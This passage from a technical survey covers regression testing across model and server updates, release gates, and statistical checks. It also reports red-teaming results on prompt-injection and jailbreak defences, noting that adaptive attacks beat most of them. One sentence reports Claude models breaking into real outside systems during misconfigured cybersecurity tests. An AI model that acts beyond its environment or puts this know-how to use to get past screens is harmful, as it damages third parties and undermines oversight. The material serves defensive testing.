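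loss(f̂) − loss(f\*) ≤ 2B(n) and loss of f̂ on the old model's successes ≤ ε + 2B(n<sub>0</sub>).

Here *n<sub>0</sub>* is the number of training examples the old model got right, and ε is the level of regression the developers chose to tolerate. *B* shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. Training without the rule against regressions has the same rate, so the rule does not make learning from more data fundamentally slower.

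The theorem does not guarantee that a particular update will have no flips. With a finite number of examples, *B* is above zero, and the theorem does not give its size for a given neural network. The theorem assumes that the training program finds the best permitted model and, for robustness, the worst possible alteration of each image. Real programs only approximate both, and RCAT used a fast, single-step attack. The theorem also assumes that the old model is independent of the new training data, which is rarely true of successive versions. Angioni and colleagues point to known techniques that could remove this assumption.

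The guarantee also covers only the property named in the rule. It applies to PCT because PCT penalizes ordinary flips, but PCT made the classifiers much easier to attack.

### Negative flips in language models

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026), Sheng and Lu compared old and new versions of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on six benchmarks each. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but every update produced negative flips, items that the old version got right and the new version got wrong, on every benchmark.

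| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Old correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
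| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

Sheng and Lu divide by the number of cases the old model got right, whereas Yan's formula divides by all cases, so Sheng and Lu's percentages are not comparable with those for the image classifiers. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, it gave wrong answers to 365 of the 1,245 MMLU-Pro questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. That is 29.3% by Sheng and Lu's definition but 12.2% by Yan's, which divides by all 3,000 questions.

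Some of the flips are due to luck. The models had to answer the multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and their accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25% that guessing would give. If both versions guessed among four options, 75% of the old model's correct answers would flip. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the flips on MATH. The update from Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 raised accuracy there by 1.8 points, yet the new version failed on 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved.

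An operator who could predict flips could send risky requests to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signals. One was the new model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its own answer. Others compared the two models. For example, likelihood drift measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one.

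Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen case that stayed correct, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85. On harder mathematics and on programming, comparisons between the versions often added useful information, but the most helpful comparison depended on the update. Combining several signals rarely improved on the best single one.

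The old model's confidence predicted the flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores from 0.74 to 0.84, but less well on HumanEval, with scores from 0.44 to 0.64. The difficulty of the questions for the old model therefore does not fully explain the flips.

All of these scores depend on knowing which answers the old model got right, but nobody has that information in live use. Low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong. When Sheng and Lu included all questions, the score for the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

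The researchers also simulated an operator who sends the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. In three trials, the signal that compared versions caught between 26.7% and 30.8% of the flips. Overall accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, on HumanEval after an update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, where it rose by 1.8 points, or about three of the 164 problems. In the other two, the old model's mistakes on the redirected requests cancelled the benefit. The researchers chose the signals after seeing the results, so an operator who had to choose in advance might do worse.

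The models in this study are small, and the newest dates from April 2025. The rates may differ for larger models that reason before answering. Testers can count flips for any model whose answers they can grade, but several of the warning signals require access to the model's internal values, which companies that sell only online access usually do not provide.

### Security of generated code across versions

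Tests of code-writing models usually measure whether the code works. *ReCatcher*, a regression-testing tool by Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), also compares models by how fast their code runs and whether it contains errors such as missing imports. In their tests, GPT-4o handled missing imports up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, an October 2026 study by Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, tracked the security of code generated by three generations of models from seven families. The researchers used 119 programming tasks in five languages and collected 100 programs per task from each of 32 models, 380,800 in all. The prompts did not mention security. A functional test checked whether each program did its job, and a security test ran it on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness.

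The main measure is the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and pass the security test. For the most recent flagship models tested, the gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of programs that worked and were secure rose in every model family, so the newer models were safer overall. Google's gap hardly changed because its share of working programs rose about as much, from 69% to 94%.

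Several weaknesses nevertheless returned or grew worse:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated integer overflows, in which a number exceeds the largest value its format can hold. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of any recent model tested.
- GPT-4o's working programs had no out-of-bounds reads on the relevant tasks, but those of OpenAI's most recent models did.
- The most recent DeepSeek models wrote unsafe deserialization into almost every working program on the tasks that tested for it.
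- GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses with the highest failure rates.

Manual inspection explained another regression, in tasks that ask for a program to search a text for a pattern supplied by the user. Earlier models wrote a plain text search. The most recent flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the pattern as a regular expression, which is a pattern written in a small search language. Some regular expressions take an extremely long time to process, so an attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can exhaust the server's processor. The newer code is more flexible, and a functional test would probably not reveal the problem.

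Some weakness types were tested with only one or two tasks, so these results are better evidence about particular programs than about whole classes of error. They still support the researchers' advice to rerun security checks whenever a team changes its coding model, and to compare the results for each type of weakness. Out-of-bounds reads and unsafe deserialization are the same mistakes that exposed Ollama and LMCache. A team that uses a coding model to maintain an inference server could introduce these mistakes by updating the model, even if the server's requirements stay the same.

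### Why replaying old attacks is not enough

A tester who has saved successful attacks on the old model can run them again on the new one. This takes little effort and shows whether those attacks still work, but it cannot reveal robustness negative flips. By definition, these occur on inputs where the tester found no successful attack on the old model, so the saved set has no attacks for those inputs.

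In the update from M3 to M5, for example, the tester would have saved attacks for the 831 images on which M3 failed. When replayed on M5, none of these attacks should succeed on the 144 images that became resistant, and some may also fail on the other 687. The replay would show a large improvement but would not test the 126 images that became attackable.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how well saved attacks on language models carry over. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and targets in 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or judging a paper by its reviews. The attacking model had up to 15 attempts and could learn from earlier answers, while the target had no memory of previous attempts.

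The researchers then replayed 62 successful series of attacks. The attacks succeeded again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% of trials against a different model. The models came from different companies, and successive versions from one company might share more weaknesses. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

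About a third of the trials failed even though the model had not changed, so a single failed replay does not show that an update fixed a weakness. Nor does a low success rate on a different model show that the model is secure, because fresh attacks may find other weaknesses. With one attempt per scenario, the attackers succeeded against the three models in 0%, 0% and 1% of cases, but with 15 attempts they succeeded in 7.9% of cases against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini.

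Gemini and Opus also had opposite weaknesses that their overall attack success rates did not show. In a larger test of selected scenarios, attackers persuaded Gemini to accept forged review scores in 47 of 60 trials, and never succeeded against Opus. But they obtained a secret password from Opus in 38 of 60 trials, and from Gemini in only 12 of 60. Switching from Gemini to Opus would have lowered a company's overall risk in this benchmark but roughly tripled its risk of leaking the password.

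### Adaptive attacks on 12 defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found an even larger difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the original evaluations had reported near-zero attack success rates, but had used fixed collections of attacks or general search methods not tailored to the defence.

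The researchers tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does office tasks with tools such as email while reading text that may contain hidden instructions. They compared the benchmark's fixed attack with an automated search that revised its attacks based on the model's responses. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack method succeeded against two models, both without a defence and with seven of the eight. The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is a separately trained model, so its result is in the second table.

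| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

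Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to emphasise the user's real request. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and checks whether its actions in the two runs are suspiciously similar. The other four are separate programs designed to detect attacks.

The fixed attack would make a poor regression test. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a team could remove its defence by accident and the test would still pass. The fixed attack would also exaggerate the security benefit of replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini. Without a defence, the fixed attack's success rate would fall from 30% to zero, while the adaptive attack's would fall only from 100% to 75%.

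MetaSecAlign and the four defences that the researchers tested on other benchmarks did no better:

| Defence | Original claim | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 2% of attacks succeed | 96% succeed |
| Data Sentinel | Almost no attacks go undetected | The attack evaded it in every trial |
| StruQ | Training protects the model against injected instructions | The attack succeeded in every case tested |
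| Circuit Breakers | Training protects the model against jailbreaks | 100% succeed |
| RPO | An optimised prompt protects the model against jailbreaks | 98% succeed |

Knowledge of the defence made some attacks more effective. On a Llama model protected by MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence and in 95% with its full design. Attackers may eventually learn how a defence works, so a test in which the tester doesn't know the design can overstate how well the defence works.

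Automated searches also miss attacks that people find. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, and 29 of its scenarios were also in their automated search. In each of these, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans because many people tried each scenario and the search had only one run. But it shows that a failed search is weak evidence of security, and the researchers themselves write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

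### Comparing two versions with fresh attacks

A tester comparing two versions of a model should run the same attack method separately against each, with the same number of attempts and the same knowledge of the defences. If the old model faced 800 attempts and the new one only 50, the new model would probably look more secure even if it were not. The attacker should also be able to learn from earlier attempts. In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, attackers who could see their previous attempts and the model's answers won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without this information won none.

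The tester then lists the cases in which an attack succeeded on only one version. For language models, the tester needs to run each case several times because both the attack and the answer can vary. Suppose an attack search succeeds in half of its runs against either version. With one run each, there is a 25% chance that it fails on the old version and succeeds on the new one, which would look like a robustness negative flip although nothing had changed. With five runs each, the chance of no success on the old version and at least one on the new one falls to about 3%.

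Saved attacks remain useful as security regression tests for weaknesses the team has already fixed, and as starting points for a new search. They also take far fewer attempts, since replaying one attack in each of 80 scenarios takes 80, while a search with up to 800 attempts per scenario can take 64,000. Many of Nasr and colleagues' searches made little progress after the first 100 to 200 attempts, so a team can often set a lower limit, as long as the limit is the same for both model versions.

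A person should read the attacks that the grading program counts as successful, because an automated search favours whatever raises its score, and the grader may be easier to fool than the model. In the tests of StruQ, where success meant making the model print a chosen phrase, the search produced attacks that repeated the phrase many times so that the model would echo it. This raised the score but provided little evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

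A new defence can also cause negative flips in ordinary work. With Protect AI or PIGuard switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 74%, so almost half of the tasks that used to work now failed. A team that looked only at attacks would have counted PIGuard as an improvement, because it lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 100% to 71%.

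## A release procedure that combines both kinds of test

If separate teams run the security and quality tests, neither sees a trade-off like the one with PIGuard, which reduced successful attacks but also impaired ordinary work. In a combined procedure, the same people see both sets of results before a release. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) is a useful starting point, as it proposes a way for companies that build on language models to control updates.

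### Contracts, test suites and gates

The proposal has three parts. A production contract states what the model must do in one application, with measurable limits. A test suite groups prompts by risk, so that a failure in one group cannot disappear in an overall average. A compatibility gate applies the contract's limits to each group separately before release. For an assistant that writes server code, for example, the contract might require over 95% of database tests to pass, all JSON output to have the right format, and security checks to find no violations.

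Chishti and colleagues tried this on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each three to five times through the web interface. Authentication and SQL functions stayed stable, but JSON tasks varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, which could break a program that reads the output. One SQL function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspect a silent change by the provider, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

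The trial shows that a small suite can expose such changes. It does not validate the thresholds, which the researchers chose by intuition. They give examples of failures but not the pass rate for each group, and they leave open how to judge whether a set of prompts covers the important behaviour and how many runs each prompt needs.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, adds a fixed regression suite that covers core tasks, forbidden advice, privacy, bias and past failures. The team runs the suite whenever the model, prompt templates, search ranking or document collection changes, and checks whether the answers still meet the same requirements, even if the wording differs. An operator who runs an inference server should also run the suite when the server, its libraries, the compiler or the GPU type changes. Zhou also recommends that different people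 design and review the tests, and that the organisation decide in advance which results block a release. The framework contains no numerical thresholds, and Zhou has not yet evaluated it across several organisations.

A fixed suite can show how much behaviour has changed before anyone grades the answers. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define the drift between two versions as

D = Pr[g<sub>t</sub>(x) ≠ g<sub>t+1</sub>(x)],

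where *g<sub>t</sub>(x)* is the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If 40 of 1,000 requests get a different type of outcome, the drift is 4%. This is not a failure in itself, but it gives the team 40 cases to inspect. If a correct answer becomes a wrong one, however, the drift is zero, because both are answers. The team should also run the old version twice to measure ordinary variation. If those two runs differ on 3% of requests, a drift of 4% means little.

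*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate that ran 38 times in four weeks on a marketing assistant. The gate measured task success, memory of the conversation, delay, safety and the use of sources. It promotes a build that meets all five targets, rejects one that misses any target by a wide margin, and holds the rest for a person to examine. It rejected two builds because only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. Conventional software tests would have let both through. But both rejections came in the first two runs of the study, and the gate never held a build, so there is little evidence about borderline cases.

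The rule for automatic rejection was also too lenient for security. It rejected a build only if the build scored below 70% of a target. The safety target was 95%, so the cutoff was 66.5%, and an assistant could fail almost a third of its safety tests and still go to a person for a decision. Abbas and colleagues treat severe harms as fixed limits that no gain in quality can offset, which is a better rule for a release gate.

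### An imagined release

Suppose an insurer runs an assistant that reads claim forms and photos, answers customers' questions and can approve payments of up to €200. The insurer wants to release a new model and a new version of vLLM together. The table shows a possible test plan with illustrative thresholds.

| Conditions | Test | Oracle: what counts as a failure | Threshold | Owner | Action on failure |
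|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, normal | Replay a day of recorded requests on both servers | Crash, unfinished answer, invalid format or long delay | No crashes; slowest 5% of answers at most 10% slower | Serving team | Keep the old server |
| Software, adversarial | Role-by-endpoint tests, security regression tests, decoder fuzzing and saved request traces | Forbidden request succeeds, invalid memory access or leaked data | None allowed | Security team | Block the release and check the live version |
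| Model, normal | 1,000 frozen claims and 300 recent ones | Wrong answer or decision | Loss of accuracy below 2 points, with 95% confidence | Quality team | Hold the release and inspect negative flips |
| Model, adversarial | Saved attacks and new adaptive attacks | Unauthorised payment or disclosure | None allowed | Red team | Remove the permission or keep the old model |
| Attacks under load | The same attacks at peak traffic | The same failures, or a skipped safety check | None allowed | Security and serving teams | Block the release |
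| Quality with defences on | The same claims with every filter active | Legitimate claim blocked or answered wrongly | Same as for the model alone | Quality and security teams | Adjust the filter and repeat both suites |

Because the model and the server change at once, the insurer should test four builds that pair each model with each server, as far as the old server can run the new model. If answers get worse when the old model runs on the new server, the new model did not cause that decline. If only the build with both changes fails, the failure comes from an interaction between them.

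When testing the software under normal conditions, the serving team cannot require identical answers, because rounding depends on the batch. It can use the rule from GRIEF to dismiss near-ties and then examine the remaining differences. It should also connect the insurer's existing client programs to the new server, since a change in message format can break a working system even if the model has no errors.

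A security fault in the new server may also exist in the old one, in which case cancelling the release does not protect anyone. If the fuzzer finds an overflow in the image decoder, the team has to check the live version immediately and perhaps switch off photograph uploads until it has a fix.

To test the model under normal conditions, the team groups claims by type, such as water damage or theft. Ma and colleagues call such groups slices, and *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which slices to test after a change, draws on their work. The result on a large enough slice is less affected by chance than the result on a single case, and more sensitive than an overall average to a decline in performance on one type of claim.

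In the attack tests, the oracle should check the payment system as well as the model's text, because an assistant might write that it cannot help and still send the instruction to pay. If an attack succeeds, the insurer can still release the new model for answering questions and let employees approve the payments.

### Attacks under load and quality tests with defences on

Batching can change whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) gave the same prompts to small language models under different batch conditions, with the temperature at 0. In tests of three models, automatic scoring flagged a change on 0.51% of safety prompts. A manual review of 63 suspected changes confirmed only 17. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected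 rate was about 0.16%, or one or two prompts in 1,000. Across 15 models, automatic scoring gave rates from zero to 2.39%, and responses to safety prompts were no more likely to change than responses to ordinary ones.

Kadadekar then repeated 55 of the suspicious cases. With vLLM's normal routines, 22 changed their label, but with VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1 none did. A team that turned this setting on only for testing would miss all 22. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing refusals with the exact model, batch setting and GPU routines that customers will use. The three models tested had at most 3 billion parameters, so larger models need their own tests.

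Heavy load can do more damage by disabling a defence. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system near its capacity may shorten the context or skip a verification step. Suppose the insurer's gateway sends each message to a program that screens for prompt injection, and lets the message through if the program doesn't reply within 200 milliseconds. The program always replies in time on a quiet test server, but 3% of its checks time out at peak traffic.

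The system would pass an attack suite run on the quiet server. It would also pass an ordinary load test, because customers still get their answers. But if the timeouts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 messages at a busy time has a 95% chance of getting at least one past the screen. Attackers can also create the load themselves. Rejecting every unchecked message would close this gap, but it would also turn away 3% of legitimate messages, so the team would have to rerun the quality suite under load after the repair.

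Running the quality suite with defences on can reveal the opposite problem. The numbers in this invented example show the share of ordinary claims that the assistant handles correctly:

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 91% | 90% |
| New model | 94% | 82% |

Comparing the models without the filter shows a gain of three points, and testing the filter with the old model shows a loss of one point. But customers would use the new model with the filter, and for them the score would fall from 90% to 82%. For example, the new model might describe injuries in more detail, and the filter might flag a doctor's note that a patient denies suicidal thoughts as dangerous. Neither the model nor the filter has become worse by itself, so only a test of both together shows the loss.

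### Telling a real change from noise

When both versions answer the same cases, the team can ignore those on which they agree. Let *b* be the number of negative flips and *c* the number of positive flips. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, divides their difference by the size that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

If nothing has changed overall, *z* exceeds 1.96 about 2.5% of the time. The next table applies the formula to two suites in which accuracy falls by three points each.

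| Cases | Negative flips | Positive flips | z | 95% interval for the loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 30/√90 ≈ 3.16 | 1.1 to 4.9 points |
| 200 | 12 | 6 | 6/√18 ≈ 1.41 | −1.1 to 7.1 points |

The larger suite gives strong evidence of a decline, while the smaller suite's result is compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a seven-point loss. Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If accuracy fell from 90% to 87% and the team treated the two runs of 1,000 cases as unrelated samples, *z* would be only about 2.1.

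The insurer's threshold requires the upper end of the interval to stay below two points. An update with equal numbers of positive and negative flips, 9% of cases in all, would pass if tested on 1,000 cases, because the upper end would be 1.9 points. With 200 cases the upper end would be 4.2 points, and the team would need more evidence. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives such results a separate verdict, "inconclusive", alongside pass and fail. A gate that blocked only statistically significant losses would approve the update even with 200 cases, and so would favour teams with small test suites.

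Testing many slices creates more false alarms. With 20 independent slices and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Before blocking the release, the team can retest a suspicious slice with new cases.

Suppose 300 independent attack attempts all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the probability of this would be 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 5%. The team can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. The result does not apply to an attacker who studies the system and invents a different method. Running each of ten prompts 30 times also does not count as 300 independent attempts.

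A rate of 1% may still be too high, because an attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be about 0.05%, and the team would need roughly 5,800 attempts without a success to demonstrate it. Limiting the number of attempts may be easier. If the insurer suspends an account after five blocked attacks, the chance of success at 1% per attempt is about 5% for each account. This works only if the gateway detects the failed attacks and the attacker cannot easily open new accounts.

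### Emergency patches, cost and overfitted suites

A full test run can take days, while attackers began sending requests to LiteLLM's vulnerable endpoint four days after the project's advisory. Zhou suggests matching the tests to the size of the change. For an urgent vLLM patch, the insurer could keep the model unchanged and run the security regression test for the flaw, the role-by-endpoint tests and a short quality suite. Maiorano's runs with 133 cases took about 13 minutes. The patched server could then go through a brief canary release while the remaining tests continue.

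Google recommends a similar division for its machine-learning pipelines, with fast tests for every new version and slow tests that run continuously in the background. The postponed tests need a deadline and an owner. The insurer also has to decide in advance what to do if one of them fails, because returning to the old server would restore the vulnerability. The insurer might switch off the affected feature instead.

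Repeated runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs of each scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, a complete check of 50 scenarios costs $25,000 to $75,000. These prices apply to long tasks with expensive models. Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each.

Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs. After each run, the program calculates how much more likely the results so far would be with a regression than without one, and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. In Bhardwaj's experiments this cut the number of runs by 78%. Checks on recorded conversations cost even less because they need no new model calls, but recordings of the old model cannot show how a new one will answer. A team can also test only the slices most likely to be affected, as *CASPER* does,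 but it should still run the complete suite regularly because a small change can alter seemingly unrelated behaviour.

Developers who see the same cases before every release may adjust prompts until those cases pass without improving the assistant overall. Maiorano's suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, and task success fell slightly as harder questions were added. Maiorano interprets this as evidence against overfitting, but developers could still have overfitted to the older questions while the new ones lowered the average. The insurer's 300 recent claims provide a more direct check. If accuracy rises by five points on the frozen suite but stays the same on recent claims, the improvement probably does not extend to customers. The team should hide some of these claims from the people who write the prompts.

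The gate needs testing too. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a test that introduced deliberate faults into a ticket-handling system. Removing key safety rules lowered the share of answers that followed policy by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on the other, and the gate blocked both versions. It also blocked a subtler fault that lowered this share by two points on one dataset. With 60 cases, two points are about one case, so a gate this strict on policy might also block a harmless update. A team should therefore run an unchanged version through its gate several times to count false alarms.

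Attack tests can also harm outsiders if the test environment is not isolated. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

### Hosted models that change without notice

An operator who rents a model through an API cannot test an update before release if the provider changes the model without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed an inexpensive way to detect such changes. Every hour, their program sent the single letter "x" to a model and requested one token in reply, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages:

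S = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> |ā<sub>i</sub> − ā′<sub>i</sub>|.

Here *n* is the number of different tokens observed, and *ā<sub>i</sub>* and *ā′<sub>i</sub>* are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in two successive periods of 24 samples. The program reported a change when *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven of them. Of these, 34 involved models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. The researchers found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The suspected changes are unconfirmed. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it regularly makes changes, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

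Using log-probabilities to monitor one model hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a method that repeatedly asks 100 algebra questions. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the OpenRouter gateway supplied log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) deals with the harder case of a customer who sees only the model's answers.

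A detected change may be an improvement, a regression or a move to different hardware, so the operator runs the frozen suite and the attacks after an alert. The method can also miss faults that affect few requests. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, as happened with Claude in August 2025, a day's 24 samples would have an 18% chance of including a misrouted request, and a single unusual sample would barely change the average. Operators still need regular quality tests and a second model to switch to.

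At least one reported example of silent change is mistaken. A study found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chishti and colleagues cite this result and say that the version had not changed, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared explicitly different versions.

### How much adversarial testing is worth

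Many companies may not need a model that resists adversarial examples. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that robust training is expensive, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and often protects against attacks that few people would attempt. For example, someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis may find it easier to alter the medical record than to manipulate the scan.

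Their argument includes a simple cost model. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. Every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the robust model makes errors on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models have equal expected losses when the robust one is less accurate by

d = pA.

With an accuracy of 95% and attacks on 1% of inputs, *d* is 0.95 points, so the robust model would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile, before counting the cost of training it.

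The result depends heavily on the cost of an attack. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, their equation gives

d = kpA / (1 − p + kp).

The robust model could be 8.7 points less accurate and still break even for *k* = 10, or almost 48 points less accurate for *k* = 100. In the insurer's case, a wrong answer about a form may take a few minutes of an employee's time, while a fraudulent payment costs up to €200 and may encourage more attempts. The proportion of attacks can also change, because people repeat and share methods that work.

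As exceptions, Raff and colleagues recommend that governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other organisations' products pay attention to robustness. In one example, attackers could study an antivirus program at home and learn which harmless text to add to malicious files, and robust machine learning was one of the few practical remedies. For many other systems, they prefer measures outside the model, such as identity checks, restricted access and regular audits of the model's decisions.

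An operator uses adversarial testing to find out whether those measures work. If the payment system pays only into the policyholder's registered bank account, a manipulated model may be unable to send money to an attacker. The insurer could then keep the more accurate model, but it would still have to attack the complete system to confirm that the account check works. Testing also takes far less computing than robust training, which Raff and colleagues say can require 100 to more than 1,000 times as much as ordinary training.

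Their argument is weaker for assistants that read untrusted text and can take actions. Most of their case studies concern classifiers or recognition systems, where an attack may require technical knowledge and many queries. Prompt injection may require only a well-written sentence in a document.

It is therefore worth running new adaptive attacks on the insurer's assistant every time its model changes. A short set of saved attacks may be enough for an internal tool that only rewords public documents. Both systems still need tests of their decoders and their access checks.

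## Laws that require testing when a system changes

The insurer in the last example could choose its own tests and thresholds, but a company that sells software for reading X-rays has less freedom. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices before sale, and usually again before any change that could significantly affect their safety or effectiveness. If a company retrained its model every few months, it could have to apply again each time.

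A US law of December 2022 lets manufacturers make planned changes to a medical device without another application to the FDA. The manufacturer describes the changes and the tests for them in advance, in a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA must authorise the plan along with the device. FDA officials stressed in a 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance*, that such plans are optional.

### The three parts of a plan

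A plan has three parts, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the expected frequency of updates. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes pass marks, which the manufacturer sets in advance.
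- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, including their effects on other software and hardware in the device.

The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan can make the device legally "adulterated" or "misbranded", as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) points out, and the FDA can then ask a court to stop sales or seize the product.

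### What the manufacturer tests before an update

The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. The comparison with the original guards against a slow decline over many updates. The tests cover the whole device as well as the model, and they also check characteristics that the change might affect unintentionally.

Developers must not have access to the test data while they retrain the model. The FDA also asks how they will avoid learning too much about a test set they reuse. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a model no better than the old one will pass by luck.

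If an update misses a pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged test file. Lowering the pass mark generally requires a new application, because it changes the plan. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for rolling back an update, but does not require a rollback for every device.

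### A retrained X-ray classifier

One of the FDA's examples is a program that examines hospital patients' chest X-rays and flags those in which a feeding tube may be misplaced, so that a radiologist can look at them first. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to catch more misplaced tubes and to support more types of X-ray machine.

The FDA's example gives the pass marks as letters instead of numbers, so the figures here are invented. The test set contains 400 images with a misplaced tube and 1,600 with a correctly placed one.

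| | Original | Retrained | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes flagged (sensitivity) | 340 (85%) | 364 (91%) | 90% | Pass |
| Correct tubes left unflagged (specificity) | 1,440 (90%) | 1,376 (86%) | 88% | Fail |

The 95% confidence interval for the new sensitivity is about 88% to 94%, so the improvement is probably real. But the new version raises 64 more false alarms, which could delay the reading of other urgent images. The manufacturer has to keep the old version and try again.

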